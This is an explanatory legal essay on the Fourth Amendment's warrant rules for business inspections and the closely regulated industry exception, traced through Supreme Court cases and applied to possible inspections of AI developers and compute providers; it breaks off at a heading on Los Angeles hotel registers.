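# Warrantless Inspection of Closely Regulated Industries under the Fourth Amendment, and Its Application to AI Developers and Compute Providers

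## What the Fourth Amendment requires before an official inspects a business

The Fourth Amendment limits the power of government officials to search people, their property and their papers. It applies to fire inspectors as well as detectives. An official ordinarily needs a warrant, which is written authority from a judge or magistrate, to enter the private part of a business against the owner's wishes. Officials can usually demand records without a warrant, but the business must have a chance to object before it faces a penalty. The Supreme Court has made an exception to these rules for "closely regulated" industries, such as gun dealing and mining, which the government supervises so heavily that their operators have a reduced expectation of privacy. Inspectors may enter these businesses without a warrant if the law authorizing the inspections meets three conditions.

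Whether Congress could put AI companies in the same position is a newer question. A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Bills define frontier developers by the computing power they use in training, their revenue or their spending. A training run is the long computation, often on thousands of specialised chips, that adjusts a model's numerical parameters, called weights. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. A compute provider runs data centres and rents computing power to others, including AI developers. An inspector might want to see how a developer guards its weights, what its safety tests found, how large a training run was, or which chips a data centre holds and who rents them.

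### What counts as a search

The Fourth Amendment forbids "unreasonable searches and seizures" and says that "no Warrants shall issue, but upon probable cause", with a supporting oath and a particular description of the place and the things sought. It does not say when an official needs a warrant. The U.S. Supreme Court stated the working rule in *Camara v. Municipal Court of the City and County of San Francisco* (1967): a search of private property without consent is unreasonable unless a valid warrant authorises it, except in a few carefully defined classes of case.

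The rule applies only to searches, and the U.S. Supreme Court uses two tests to identify one. Under the privacy test, which comes from Justice Harlan's concurring opinion in *Katz v. United States* (1967), officials conduct a search when they intrude on a reasonable expectation of privacy. The Court's most recent application is *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), in which police investigating a robbery had obtained location records from Google for phones near the scene. The Court found a search even though the records covered a short period and the third-party doctrine usually removes protection from records that a company holds. It declined to set a minimum amount of information below which the Amendment does not apply. A search violates the Amendment only if it is unreasonable, and the Court sent that question back to the court of appeals without deciding it.

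The property test is older, and the U.S. Supreme Court revived it in *US v. Jones* (2012), where police had attached a tracking device to a car. The Court held that this was a search because the government "physically occupied private property for the purpose of obtaining information". An inspector who walks uninvited into a data centre to count chips conducts a search under either test. Reading a company's usage logs over a network involves no entry, so it would probably be a search only if it met the privacy test, and companies have a weaker claim to privacy than individuals do.

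### How inspections came to need a warrant

For a time the U.S. Supreme Court treated inspections almost as an exception to the warrant requirement. In *Frank v. Maryland* (1959), a Baltimore health inspector looking for the source of a neighbourhood's rats found roughly half a ton of rodent droppings mixed with straw and debris behind a decaying house. The owner refused to let him into the basement and was fined twenty dollars. The Court upheld the conviction by five votes to four. Justice Frankfurter reasoned that the inspector sought no evidence for a prosecution, came in the daytime with grounds for suspicion, and had no power to force the door. Maryland officials had also made such inspections for some two centuries. Frankfurter rejected the alternative of a special, easier warrant for periodic inspections, calling it a "synthetic search warrant". He argued that if the Constitution required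 a warrant, courts could not relax the conditions for issuing one.

Eight years later the Court adopted more or less the device Frankfurter had rejected. Camara leased the ground floor of a San Francisco apartment building, and an inspector on a routine annual visit learned that he was living in part of it, which the building's permit apparently did not allow. Camara turned inspectors away three times because they had no warrant. Refusal was a crime punishable by up to six months in jail, and the city prosecuted him. The Court in *Camara* ruled that the city could not convict him for insisting on a warrant, and it overruled *Frank* to that extent.

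The majority accepted that a housing inspection is less hostile than a police search, but found it odd that a person should enjoy full protection only when suspected of a crime. It also pointed out that cities enforce housing codes through the criminal law. In practice, it reasoned, an occupant cannot tell whether the city needs to inspect the premises, how far the inspector may go, or whether the inspector has authority to be there. Under the old system, the occupant could find out only by refusing entry and risking conviction. A magistrate could settle these questions beforehand without second-guessing the city's decision to inspect the area. The majority also said that broad safeguards in a statute were no substitute for individual review. The exception for closely regulated industries later departed from that position.

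Camara wanted inspectors to show probable cause to believe that his own rooms violated the code, as police must show probable cause to believe that stolen goods are in a particular house. The Court did not go that far. Faulty wiring is often invisible from the street, so a city that waited for evidence about each building would miss much of the danger. The Court weighed that need against the intrusion and found area-wide inspections reasonable because they had a long history of public acceptance, no other method seemed likely to work, and they were neither personal nor aimed at finding evidence of crime. Probable cause therefore exists when reasonable legislative or administrative standards for an inspection are satisfied for the building in question. A warrant issued on this basis is called an administrative warrant.

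Suppose a city's fire department adopts a written rule that inspectors will check the wiring of every warehouse more than forty years old once every three years, and one owner refuses entry. The inspector gives a magistrate a sworn statement that includes the rule, the warehouse's age and the date of its last inspection, four years ago. It also says that the inspector will examine electrical panels, wiring and exits during business hours. The magistrate can issue a warrant on this statement without evidence that anything is wrong with this warehouse. If the last inspection had taken place eight months ago, the inspector would need some other ground, such as a complaint. A request to read the owner's letters would fail because they have nothing to do with wiring. A detective looking for stolen goods could not rely on the rule either, because that search requires reason to believe the goods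 are in this warehouse.

Justice Clark wrote the dissent for three members of the Court, and it appears with the U.S. Supreme Court's *See v. City of Seattle* (1967), decided the same day as *Camara*. Clark predicted that willing magistrates would rubber-stamp the "newfangled" warrants, and he doubted the majority's assumption that most people would let inspectors in. In San Francisco, where the law required householders to admit them, inspectors met fewer than ten refusals in a year. In Portland, Oregon, where the programme was voluntary, householders refused 2,540 of 16,171 inspectors' calls, about one in six. The Portland figure may overstate the problem, since a refusal there ended the matter, while after *Camara* it would lead to a warrant. The rubber-stamp objection is harder to answer. A magistrate who asks mainly whether a building falls under a standard will seldom have grounds to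 refuse a warrant, so the protection comes mostly from requiring the agency to write the standard down and follow it.

*See* brought businesses under the same rule. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the conviction of a man who had refused to let a fire inspector into his locked commercial warehouse during a routine city-wide canvass. It held that officials need a warrant to enter, without consent, the parts of a business that are not open to the public. But the Court added that officials may reasonably inspect businesses in many more situations than homes. It also said that a warrant issued before any refusal may be reasonable, because surprise can be crucial in business inspections. It did not rule on licensing schemes that require an inspection before a business opens or sells a product, leaving those to be decided case by case. In *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978), the Court applied the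 warrant rule to federal workplace-safety inspections.

The 1967 decisions kept the warrant requirement but changed what an inspector must show to get a warrant, although commentators, including Hans (2018) in *Curing Administrative Search Decay*, sometimes describe them as the start of an exception to that requirement. Following the legal scholar Eve Brensike Primus, Hans finds that the early cases allowed searches without individual suspicion only when the intrusion was small and served health or safety, when rules confined the officials' discretion, and when no programme based on individual suspicion could achieve the same purpose.

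### Demands for records

Much of what a regulator wants from a business is in paper or electronic records, which the regulator can often obtain without entering the premises. An administrative subpoena is an agency's order to produce documents or testimony, issued without a judge's approval. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Oklahoma Press Publishing Co. v. Walling* (1946), two newspaper companies resisted subpoenas for wage and hour records, arguing that the government was fishing for violations. The Court distinguished an actual search from a "constructive" one, in which nobody enters and the company hands over papers under an order that a court can review. A constructive search doesn't require a pending charge. It meets the Constitution's probable cause requirement if a court finds that Congress authorised the investigation, that its purpose is one Congress may pursue, and that the documents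 are relevant. The agency must also specify the documents adequately and ask for no more than the inquiry needs.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950) shows how little the Fourth Amendment can require when an agency demands reports from a business. The Federal Trade Commission had obtained a court decree against salt producers over their pricing. More than four years after the companies reported compliance, it ordered them to file new, detailed reports showing that they were still obeying, though it had no evidence that they were not. Two companies refused, and the government sued for the reports and for $100 a day from each. The Court ruled for the government, holding that it is enough for the inquiry to be within the agency's authority, the demand not too indefinite and the information reasonably relevant. Even "official curiosity" would be enough, because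 an agency that enforces the law, like a grand jury, may want assurance that the law is being obeyed. The Court added that corporations cannot claim equality with individuals in the right to privacy.

Under the same opinion, a demand exceeds the agency's power if it is too sweeping or too unrelated to the inquiry. A company should first ask the agency to narrow an excessive demand, which neither salt company had done. The companies worried that the government might let daily penalties mount while it avoided a court test. The Court was not prepared to say that judges would be powerless against such a tactic, but it did not specify a remedy.

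Precompliance review is the chance to contest a demand before a neutral decision-maker without first being punished for refusing. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Donovan v. Lone Steer, Inc.* (1984) shows how it can take the place of a warrant. A Labor Department officer entered the lobby of a North Dakota motel and restaurant and served an employee with a subpoena ordering the business to bring payroll and sales records to a government office. A lower court held that the officer needed a warrant. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, since he had gone only where any customer could go. The business could object to the subpoena in court before facing any penalty, but it could not insist that a judge approve the subpoena in advance.

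A warrant and a reviewable subpoena protect a business at different moments. A magistrate reviews the government's reasons for a warrant before anyone enters, usually without hearing from the owner, and the inspector can then arrive unannounced and look around. An agency can issue a subpoena without prior approval and on weaker grounds, but the business has time to consult a lawyer, collects the documents itself and can take its objections to a judge. The government loses the element of surprise, which gives a company that intends to deceive time to alter files. An inspector who reads only what the company produces will also miss any server the company left out of those documents.

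### Four lawful routes

In *Camara*, the Court left officials free to act promptly in emergencies, citing the seizure of unwholesome food and health quarantines as examples. Outside emergencies, an official has four ways to inspect a business or its records. The fourth, warrantless inspection of a closely regulated business, must satisfy the Burger test, named after *New York v. Burger* (1987), which requires a substantial government interest, a need to inspect without a warrant, and statutory terms that adequately substitute for a warrant.

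| Route | What the government needs | Who reviews it, and when | Can the visit be a surprise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | Permission from someone entitled to give it | Nobody beforehand | Yes, if the owner agrees at the door |
| Administrative warrant | A reasonable inspection standard that covers the premises | A magistrate, before entry | Yes, if the magistrate issues it in advance |
| Reviewable subpoena | Legal authority, a relevant purpose and a definite request | A judge, if the business objects, before any penalty | No |
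| Closely regulated exception | A statute that passes the Burger test | A court, if someone challenges the statute or the visit | Yes |

A subpoena will often be enough to obtain a developer's test results or a compute provider's billing records. The exception matters more when officials want to enter a building, or to see records on the spot before anyone can alter them. Even then, its advantage over an administrative warrant may be smaller than it looks, because the warrant is easy to get and can still allow a surprise inspection. The exception spares the government from applying to a magistrate before each inspection, which matters more when inspections are frequent.

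### Challenging the law or challenging the visit

A business can bring a facial or an as-applied challenge to an inspection law. A facial challenge is to the law as a whole, according to EFF, a digital-rights organisation that filed a brief in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015). In an as-applied challenge, the business accepts that the law may be valid in general but disputes what officials did, or propose to do, in its own case. A facial challenge is normally harder to win, because a law with some valid applications may survive it.

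Los Angeles relied on that point in *Patel* to defend an ordinance that let police inspect hotel guest registers on demand. The city argued that the ordinance could not be void on its face because some inspections would be constitutional, such as those made in an emergency or with a warrant. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides City of Los Angeles v. Patel* explains that the U.S. Supreme Court did not treat these searches as applications of the ordinance, because police could carry them out without it. The Court considered only the searches that no other law authorised, and it struck the ordinance down because hotel operators had no opportunity for precompliance review.

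The same reasoning would apply to a federal law on AI inspections. If its text lacked the safeguards the Constitution requires, one developer's facial challenge could stop the programme for every company, perhaps before the first inspection. If the text were constitutional but an inspector went beyond it, the developer could challenge only that inspection.

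## Why businesses in regulated trades receive less protection

The closely regulated exception developed in four U.S. Supreme Court decisions between 1970 and 1981, involving a caterer, a pawnbroker, a plumbing firm and a stone quarry. The justices gave several reasons for allowing warrantless inspections of some businesses: the government had long supervised the trade, the owner had entered it knowing that inspectors would come, an owner warned of an inspection could hide violations, and the law already limited the inspector much as a warrant would. How far the exception reaches depends on which reason it rests on. An exception based on history cannot cover an industry that barely existed ten years ago, while one based on the wording of the statute gives Congress much more room.

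### Liquor and the long history of inspection

The U.S. Supreme Court case *Colonnade Catering Corp. v. United States* (1970) began when a federal tax agent, a guest at a party at a New York catering business, noticed a possible violation of the liquor tax law. Agents returned during another party, inspected the cellar without the manager's consent and asked him to open a locked liquor storeroom. He told them only the company's president could open it. The president arrived, refused, and asked whether they had a warrant. They said they did not need one, and an agent broke the lock. The agents took bottles they apparently suspected the caterer of refilling, and the caterer sued to get them back.

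The government relied on the history of liquor inspection. An English law of 1660 let commissioners enter brewing houses on demand, and Massachusetts passed a similar law in 1692. In 1791, the year the Fourth Amendment took effect, Congress taxed spirits and gave federal officers broad powers to inspect distilleries and importers' premises without a warrant. The Court also quoted its 1886 decision in *Boyd v. United States*, in which it had noted that the Congress that proposed the Amendment had passed a customs law in 1789 with comparable powers of seizure, so its members evidently did not think such searches unreasonable. The Court agreed that Congress has broad power to design liquor inspections, and held that the warrant rule of *See* did not apply to them.

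The caterer still won. Congress had let agents enter during business hours to inspect liquor and records, and had set a $500 penalty for refusing to admit them, but it had not authorised them to break locks. The Court therefore held that agents who were refused entry could not force their way in without a warrant. It added that where Congress authorises inspections but sets no rules for how to conduct them, the ordinary restrictions of the Fourth Amendment apply. Chief Justice Burger, one of three dissenters, found it hard to believe that Congress meant to let dealers avoid inspection by paying $500. That was then the price of four or five cases of spirits, so a dealer with a roomful of illegal liquor would do better to pay. The justices disagreed about what Congress had authorised, however, and Burger noted that the majority saw no violation of the Constitution.

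History is good evidence of what the founding generation thought about liquor, but it can't easily be applied to other trades. The early laws were also mostly tax laws. According to the passage from *Boyd* that the Court quoted, the government has its own interest in taxable goods and may keep them under observation until someone pays the duty. A safety inspector has no similar claim on the contents of a mine or workshop.

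### Guns, notice and the need for surprise

In *United States v. Biswell* (1972), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the warrantless seizure of two sawed-off rifles from a pawnbroker's shop was reasonable. The pawnbroker had a federal licence to sell sporting weapons. A city policeman and a federal Treasury agent visited his shop, where the agent inspected the books and asked to enter a locked gun storeroom. When the pawnbroker asked if he had a warrant, the agent said no and gave him a copy of the section of the Gun Control Act of 1968 that let officials enter a dealer's premises during business hours to examine firearms and required records. The pawnbroker replied, "Well, that's what it says so I guess it's okay," and unlocked the door. The agent found the rifles, which the licence did not cover, and the pawnbroker was convicted of dealing in such weapons without paying a special tax of $200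 a year.

Justice White, writing for the majority, conceded that federal control of guns was "not as deeply rooted in history" as control of liquor. The statute was about four years old. He relied instead on the public interest in tracing weapons and keeping them from dangerous buyers, and on the practical needs of inspection. The building-code violations in *See* were hard to conceal or correct quickly, so a city could get a warrant without much hindering enforcement, but guns are easy to move. White concluded that inspections would deter dealers only if they were unannounced and perhaps frequent, and that a warrant requirement could easily frustrate them. He added that a warrant would give dealers negligible protection if magistrates left the agency enough flexibility over the time, scope and frequency of its visits.

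White thought the loss of privacy was small because a dealer who chooses this business and accepts a federal licence knows that officials will inspect his guns and records. Each year the government sent every licensee an updated compilation of the rules that described the dealer's duties and the inspector's powers. White wrote that the dealer "is not left to wonder" about the inspector's purposes or the limits of his task.

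This passage combines notice with choice, but a dealer can have notice without having had a choice. He has notice if the law tells him what inspectors may examine and why. He had a choice only if he knew this before he committed himself to the trade and could have gone into another one. By passing a clear law, Congress can give notice to everyone in an industry, including people who were already in business and so never had that choice. Nine years later, their lack of choice became the main point of contention in the case about quarries.

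White wrote that the legality of a regulatory inspection carefully limited in time, place and scope depends on a valid statute, not on consent. He compared the pawnbroker to a householder who lets in officers with a valid warrant because the alternative is prosecution or forced entry. The warrant makes that search lawful even if the householder would prefer no search, just as the statute makes the inspection lawful.

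Justice Douglas, who had written the opinion in *Colonnade*, dissented. He observed that the gun law's inspection clause was virtually identical to the liquor clause, which had not authorised forced entry. In his view, a search over the owner's objection is forcible whether or not anyone breaks a lock. He also relied on *Bumper v. North Carolina* (1968), which held that a person who gives way to a claim of legal authority has not consented. White had distinguished *Bumper* because the police there relied on a warrant never shown to be valid, whereas the Treasury agent relied on a valid statute. Douglas replied that this distinction presupposes that consent is irrelevant. He was right, and the majority had in fact decided that consent was irrelevant. After *Biswell*, the inspection law itself must be reasonable, because the owner's grudging "okay" does not help justify the search.

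### Workplace safety and the limit of the exception

The government regulates nearly every business in some way, so if regulation alone removed the need for a warrant, little would remain of *See*. The U.S. Supreme Court faced this problem in *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978). In September 1975, an inspector from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace-safety agency, entered the customer area of an electrical and plumbing business in Pocatello, Idaho, and asked to see where the employees worked. Bill Barlow, the president, asked whether anybody had complained. The inspector said nobody had, and that the firm had turned up in the agency's selection process. Barlow refused to let him in without a warrant, and refused again in January when the agency returned with a court order. By five votes to three, the Court held the inspection statute unconstitutional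 to the extent that it allowed inspections without a warrant or its equivalent.

The government tried to extend the historical argument to the whole economy. It said that all businesses in interstate commerce had long been under federal supervision, because a 1936 law had set minimum wages and maximum hours for firms with government contracts. White, again writing for the majority, disagreed, reasoning that a rule about contractors' wages had hardly prepared every American employer for detailed regulation of working conditions. He wrote that the government wanted to turn the exceptions made in the liquor and gun cases into the rule. Those trades were different because they had "a long tradition of close government supervision", of which anyone entering them must already be aware. An owner who enters such a business has voluntarily accepted the regulation that comes with it. It would be a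 fiction to say that a firm accepts the same regulation merely by doing business across state lines, because few firms can avoid doing so.

The government also drew an analogy with labour law, under which employers who let workers onto their property must allow some union activity there. White answered that employees may report whatever they see at work, but their presence does not give officials a right to enter. Without a warrant, an inspector may look only at what any member of the public could see.

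The government's best argument was that inspections needed surprise, since many safety violations are quick to fix or disguise. White gave this argument less weight than he had in *Biswell*. He expected most owners to admit inspectors voluntarily, and he pointed out that an agency could get a warrant without telling the owner and then return unannounced. Under the agency's own regulation, inspectors who were refused entry also had to stop, ask the reason and report to their superiors, who would seek a court order if necessary, so owners could already gain time to fix or hide violations by refusing entry.

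White's strongest argument was that inspectors were free to choose their targets. The statute covered any workplace of any employer in interstate commerce. It required inspectors to come at reasonable times and act reasonably, but set no standard for choosing which businesses to inspect. White wrote that this left officials in the field with "almost unbridled discretion" about when to search and whom. Barlow's question at the door was fair, and even the agency's application for a court order did not explain why his firm fell within the inspection programme. As the Court had reasoned in *Camara*, a warrant would have settled such doubts beforehand.

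Justice Stevens's dissent disputed nearly every step of the majority's reasoning. He thought the Court should defer to Congress on whether inspectors needed to arrive without a warrant. If owners could refuse entry, more of them would, and the agency might end up getting warrants in advance for every visit, creating the burden that White had dismissed. Stevens regarded the warrant as a formality because inspectors already carried credentials that an owner could check with a toll-free call, and the statute already described what they could inspect. He also rejected both grounds for treating gun dealers differently from plumbers. The gun law dated only from 1968, he argued, so the exception could not depend on long regulation. Nor did gun dealers really consent to inspection, since they obeyed the law because Congress had passed it, as Barlow was expected to do.

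His remarks on the age of regulation and on consent have held up better than his view of the warrant. White's phrase about a long tradition did not describe *Biswell*, White's own earlier decision. Credentials, however, prove that a visitor is an inspector without explaining why he chose this business.

The decision worried people who enforced other inspection laws. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Supreme Court Invalidates Warrantless Entry Under OSHA* (1978) warned of substantial repercussions for environmental enforcement, even though White had tried to limit the holding to the facts of the case. Stevens thought the decision cast doubt on provisions in other federal laws, including those on mine safety and meat inspection. White's opinion addressed this concern, saying that whether a warrant was required would depend on each statute's enforcement needs and privacy guarantees, and that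 some of the laws covered a single industry where regulation was already pervasive enough for the exception.

### Mines, quarries and the objection that the rules were new

The mine-safety law reached the U.S. Supreme Court three years later, in *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981). In July 1978 a federal inspector visited the quarries of the Waukesha Lime and Stone Company in Wisconsin to see whether it had corrected 25 violations from an earlier inspection. After about an hour the company's president, Douglas Dewey, told him to stop until he had a warrant. The Labor Department sued for an order forbidding further refusals. The trial court ruled for the company because surface quarries had come under federal safety regulation only in 1966 and so had no long tradition of supervision.

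The Federal Mine Safety and Health Act of 1977 was much more specific than the workplace-safety law. It required inspectors to visit

- every underground mine at least four times a year;
- every surface mine, including quarries, at least twice a year;
- every mine that generated explosive gases at irregular intervals of 5, 10 or 15 days;
- any mine with previous violations, to see whether the operator had corrected them;
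- any mine at once, if a miner or miners' representative reported a violation or an imminent danger.

The Act prohibited advance notice of inspections. It also required the department to keep operators informed of proposed standards, and operators could find the standards in force in the Act or in published regulations.

Justice Marshall, writing for the majority, accepted that inspections had to be unannounced largely because Congress had found that they did. A Senate report had described the "notorious ease" with which operators could hide hazards if they knew an inspector was coming. Marshall also held that the Act protected owners as well as a warrant would. A warrant may be unnecessary, he wrote, when federal regulation of an industry is so comprehensive and defined that an owner "cannot help but be aware" of periodic inspections for specific purposes. Operators knew from the Act that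 inspectors would come, roughly how often, and what they would check. Officials had little freedom to decide which mines to visit or which violations to look for.

Marshall also said that inspections may become objectionable if they are too random, infrequent or unpredictable. A business could therefore have a stronger complaint about one visit in ten years than about four a year, because Marshall was concerned about arbitrary selection. An owner who is inspected as often as every other owner has little reason to think that an official has singled him out, whereas an unexpected visit could have any motive.

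The Act also did not allow inspectors to force entry. If an operator refused, the department had to sue in federal court for an injunction against future refusals. There the operator could argue that the search exceeded the department's authority or ask the court to protect an unusual privacy interest. Marshall cited a case in which a court of appeals had ordered inspectors to keep a mine's trade secrets confidential. This process resembles precompliance review, but it did not protect the operator from punishment. The department's regulations also provided for a civil penalty for denying entry, and an administrative judge had already upheld a $1,000 penalty in this case. An operator could contest a penalty through several levels of review, but only by first refusing entry and risking the penalty.

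The company had won in the lower court by arguing that warrantless inspection requires a long history of regulation. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's transcript of the hearing, a justice asked the government's lawyer whether pervasive regulation was enough or whether it also needed a long history. Marshall wrote that the pervasiveness and regularity of the regulation ultimately determine whether a warrant is needed. The regulation's age will often be an important factor in judging how pervasive it is, but cannot be the only test. Otherwise, he wrote, new industries such as nuclear power, with "enormous potential safety and health problems", could never be subject to warrantless inspection, even under the most carefully structured programme, a result he called absurd. Nuclear power was only an illustration, since the Court had no nuclear plant before it, but Marshall used it to reject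 the company's argument.

Justice Stewart dissented, with support from the text of *Barlow's*, where the Court had said that a long tradition of supervision distinguished the excepted trades. He understood the exception as a form of implied consent, which makes sense only if the restrictions exist before the owner goes into business. Quarries had existed since the beginning of the Republic, but Congress began to regulate them closely only in 1966. He quoted a court of appeals' view that it was more accurate to say that regulation had "entered" the quarry operator's business than that the operator had submitted to regulation. He also objected that, under the majority's logic, the Fourth Amendment gives less protection as the government's regulatory power grows, when people need more. He warned that Congress could now avoid the Amendment in any industry by labeling it dangerous, regulating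 it heavily and sending in inspectors without warrants.

Stewart was the only member of the *Barlow's* majority who read that decision this way. The other four, including its author, White, were in the *Dewey* majority, so they presumably had not meant the phrase about long tradition as a fixed requirement. Stewart's warning about Congress is harder to dismiss. Marshall's opinion in *Dewey* did require a hazardous industry and a carefully drawn statute, but he readily found the hazard. Congress had made no specific findings about stone quarries, and he treated their inclusion in the Act as presumptively equivalent to a finding that quarrying was inherently dangerous. Stewart objected that limestone quarries, gravel pits and underground coal mines have very different injury rates, and that the majority had ignored the material showing this.

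Justice Rehnquist, who agreed only with the result, tested the majority's reasoning by comparing mining with illegal drugs. The government has regulated illegal drugs pervasively, and for longer than mining, yet the Court would surely strike down a law that let officers search, without a warrant, any property they reasonably thought might contain drugs. His example shows that heavy regulation is not enough by itself for the exception to apply. The trade must also be lawful, and the inspections must enforce its rules rather than search for evidence of crime.

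### Whether a licence is consent

One possible explanation for the exception is that the pawnbroker and the caterer, who both held federal licences or tax stamps, consented to inspection by accepting them. On this view, nobody has to sell guns or liquor, and the government may decide who does so and on what conditions. A person who takes a licence knowing that inspection is one of the conditions has agreed to it, and cannot keep the licence while refusing the inspection. White borrowed this idea in *Barlow's* when he quoted an earlier opinion that a businessman in a regulated industry "in effect consents to the restrictions placed upon him".

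Consent normally has to be free, however, and people often need a licence to earn a living in their trade. Someone who has run a business for twenty years and must now accept a licence or close has little real choice. Also, if taking a licence waived the right to object to searches, a city could make every restaurant licence conditional on letting the police search the owner's house. The unconstitutional-conditions doctrine addresses this danger by limiting the government's power to demand that people give up a constitutional right in exchange for a benefit, even one that it could lawfully refuse them. A court applying the doctrine looks at the connection between the condition and the benefit. Inspecting a restaurant's kitchen is obviously connected to a licence to serve food, unlike searching the owner's bedroom.

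New York's harness-racing regulator put such a waiver in its licence applications, but the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, held it at least partly ineffective in *Anobile v. Pelligrino* (2002). Owners, trainers and grooms had to sign a statement giving up the right to object to "any search" within the grounds of a racetrack, including searches of their persons and of any premises they occupied there. One day in December 1997, two dozen of the regulator's staff and a drug-sniffing dog searched barns, vehicles and about a hundred dormitory rooms at Yonkers Raceway, from about seven in the morning until eight at night. Two of the people who sued had been using their rooms as homes, and one of them slept there about four nights a week.

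The trial court had treated the signed applications as equivalent to consent, but the appeals court disagreed about the dormitory rooms. It held that consent must be a free and unconstrained choice, and noted that making someone choose between their job and their constitutional rights can amount to coercion. There was no evidence that the licensees knew they could refuse the waiver, or that they could refuse it and still work at the track. The court relied on its 1984 decision that prison officers did not consent to strip searches by accepting the job and a rule book that warned them of searches.

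The court in *Anobile* treated the licence waiver as notice and declined to enforce it as a contract, but it did not adopt a general rule that such waivers are void. It upheld the searches of barns and vehicles without asking whether anyone had consented, because it found them reasonable under the racing regulations and the state needs no consent for a reasonable search. The waiver was therefore not needed to justify searching business premises. The court also held that the notice in the application had somewhat reduced the residents' expectation of privacy, though not by enough to allow a warrantless search of a home.

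The Supreme Court's decisions also suggest that a licence is not blanket consent to searches. If it were, the caterer in *Colonnade* should have lost, since he held both a state licence and a federal tax stamp. Justice White would also have had no reason in *Biswell* to examine the limits on the time, place and scope of the inspection, since the dealer would already have agreed to any search.

### Access as a permit condition under the Takings Clause

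A licence condition may raise a separate question under the Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), growers challenged a California regulation that gave union organisers a right to enter farms and talk to workers. According to Abbott & Kindermann's *U.S. Supreme Court Holds That Temporary Access to Private Property* (2021), organisers could come for up to three hours a day on 120 days a year. The Court held by six votes to three that this was a per se physical taking, so California owed compensation regardless of how much the visits had harmed the farms.

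Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the ruling would not require compensation for every inspection programme, even though inspectors also enter private property against the owner's wishes. Under the exceptions, as summarised in *Safety, Health, and Union Access in Cedar Point Nursery* (Sachs, 2022), the government may require access as a condition of a benefit, or to avoid a risk to the public, if it is pursuing a legitimate public purpose. The benefits in question are permits, licences and registrations, according to Lewis & Clark Law School's environmental law blog. Roberts expected that health and safety inspections "will generally not constitute takings". The union regulation fell outside the exception because, in his view, it was not germane to any benefit the farms received or any risk they posed to the public.

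The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby that supported the growers, also argued in its brief that a duty to admit government inspectors is often a reasonable condition of a licence. It based this argument on the unconstitutional-conditions doctrine. Used this way, the doctrine forbids only some conditions.

Justice Breyer, in dissent, was less confident and listed inspection laws that the new rule might threaten, from food inspection to preschool licensing. Legal Planet's *Supreme Court Finds California Labor Access Regulation Works* (2021) raised the same concern about environmental and public health programmes, which Roberts had protected only "generally". The Regulatory Review's *Applying the Takings Clause to Regulatory Access* (2021) asked why courts should give less weight to California's judgment that workers need access to organisers than to a judgment about health or safety.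 It suggested that Roberts may have meant to distinguish public officials from private parties with a role in a regulatory scheme. If he did, a programme that sends private assessors onto a company's premises would be more vulnerable to a takings claim than one that sends government employees.

The Supreme Court's decision in *Cedar Point* was about compensation, so it settles less about searches than its language of conditions and benefits may suggest. The growers had also brought a Fourth Amendment claim, but it failed in the court of appeals, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid*. A licence condition might be closely enough related to public safety that the government owes the owner no compensation, yet leave inspectors so free to choose their targets that the searches are unreasonable. A government that wants to inspect licensed businesses therefore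 has to satisfy both the Takings Clause and the Fourth Amendment.

### Which justification bears the weight

The main reason these businesses receive less protection is that the statute limits the inspections. A long history of regulation matters less, because the caterer won despite three centuries of liquor inspections, while the pawnbroker and the quarry company lost under laws that were only a few years old. Long regulation helps to show that the rules are settled and that owners know them, but a detailed new statute can show the same thing. The owner's choice to enter a regulated trade doesn't explain the reduced protection either. The quarry company had to accept inspections under a law that Congress extended to an existing trade, so it could not seriously be said to have volunteered.

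The need for surprise explains why Congress might want inspections without warrants, but it doesn't explain why the Court allowed them for mines and not for workshops. In both, an owner can quickly conceal hazards, and an inspector could get a warrant in advance without telling the owner. The more important difference was in the laws, which gave the mine inspector a list of places to visit and a minimum number of visits to each, but let the workplace inspector go almost anywhere without explaining his choice. A warrant protects a business mainly by confining the inspector and telling the owner what to expect. As Marshall argued, a business loses little without a warrant if a statute already does both.

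Without a limit, this reasoning would let Congress abolish the warrant rule of *See* by writing an inspection timetable for every employer in the country. The limit is that the industry itself must be closely regulated, and *Barlow's* still matters for that requirement. Mining had a notorious safety record and its own body of rules, whereas the workplace law in *Barlow's* covered businesses that had little in common except employees. The Court later arranged these considerations into the three conditions of *Burger*. In *Patel*, it counted only four industries that it had ever treated as closely regulated, which suggests that Stewart's fear of industry-by-industry exemptions has not come true so far.

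An AI developer that was already training models when Congress passed a licensing law would be in much the same position as the quarry company. It could truthfully say that it had never chosen to enter a regulated trade, but under *Dewey* that would not be enough to keep inspectors out. It would have a better case if the law let officials decide which developers to visit, how often, and what to inspect.

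## Which industries count as closely regulated

There is no official list of closely regulated industries. *Johnson v. Smith* (Hartz, 2024), a federal appeals decision about Kansas dog kennels, quotes the definition in *Burger*, under which the category depends on "the pervasiveness and regularity" of the regulation and its effect on the owner's expectation of privacy. Almost every trade has rules, so a judge has to decide how much regulation is enough and whether anything besides regulation matters. The exception is available only for businesses in the category, and even they can still win if the inspection law fails the *Burger* test.

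*Burger* concerned a car junkyard in New York City, the most recent type of business that the Supreme Court has classed as closely regulated. Police officers asked the owner for his licence and his record of the cars and parts he held. He had neither, so they copied down identification numbers and found that he possessed stolen vehicles and parts. As Hartz recounts, the Court held that the trade was closely regulated because state law required operators to hold a licence, keep records open to inspection, and mark their registration number on their premises, their paperwork and the vehicles and parts they handled. The Court counted 38 similar state laws. New York's statute was less than ten years old, but the Court treated car junkyards as a new branch of the junk and second-hand trade, which the city had been able to inspect without a warrant for at least 140 years.

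After *Burger*, a government could argue that a licence, a register and a few rules about display were enough to make a trade closely regulated, especially if it had developed from one with a long history of regulation. Los Angeles made a similar argument about hotels.

### The hotel registers of Los Angeles

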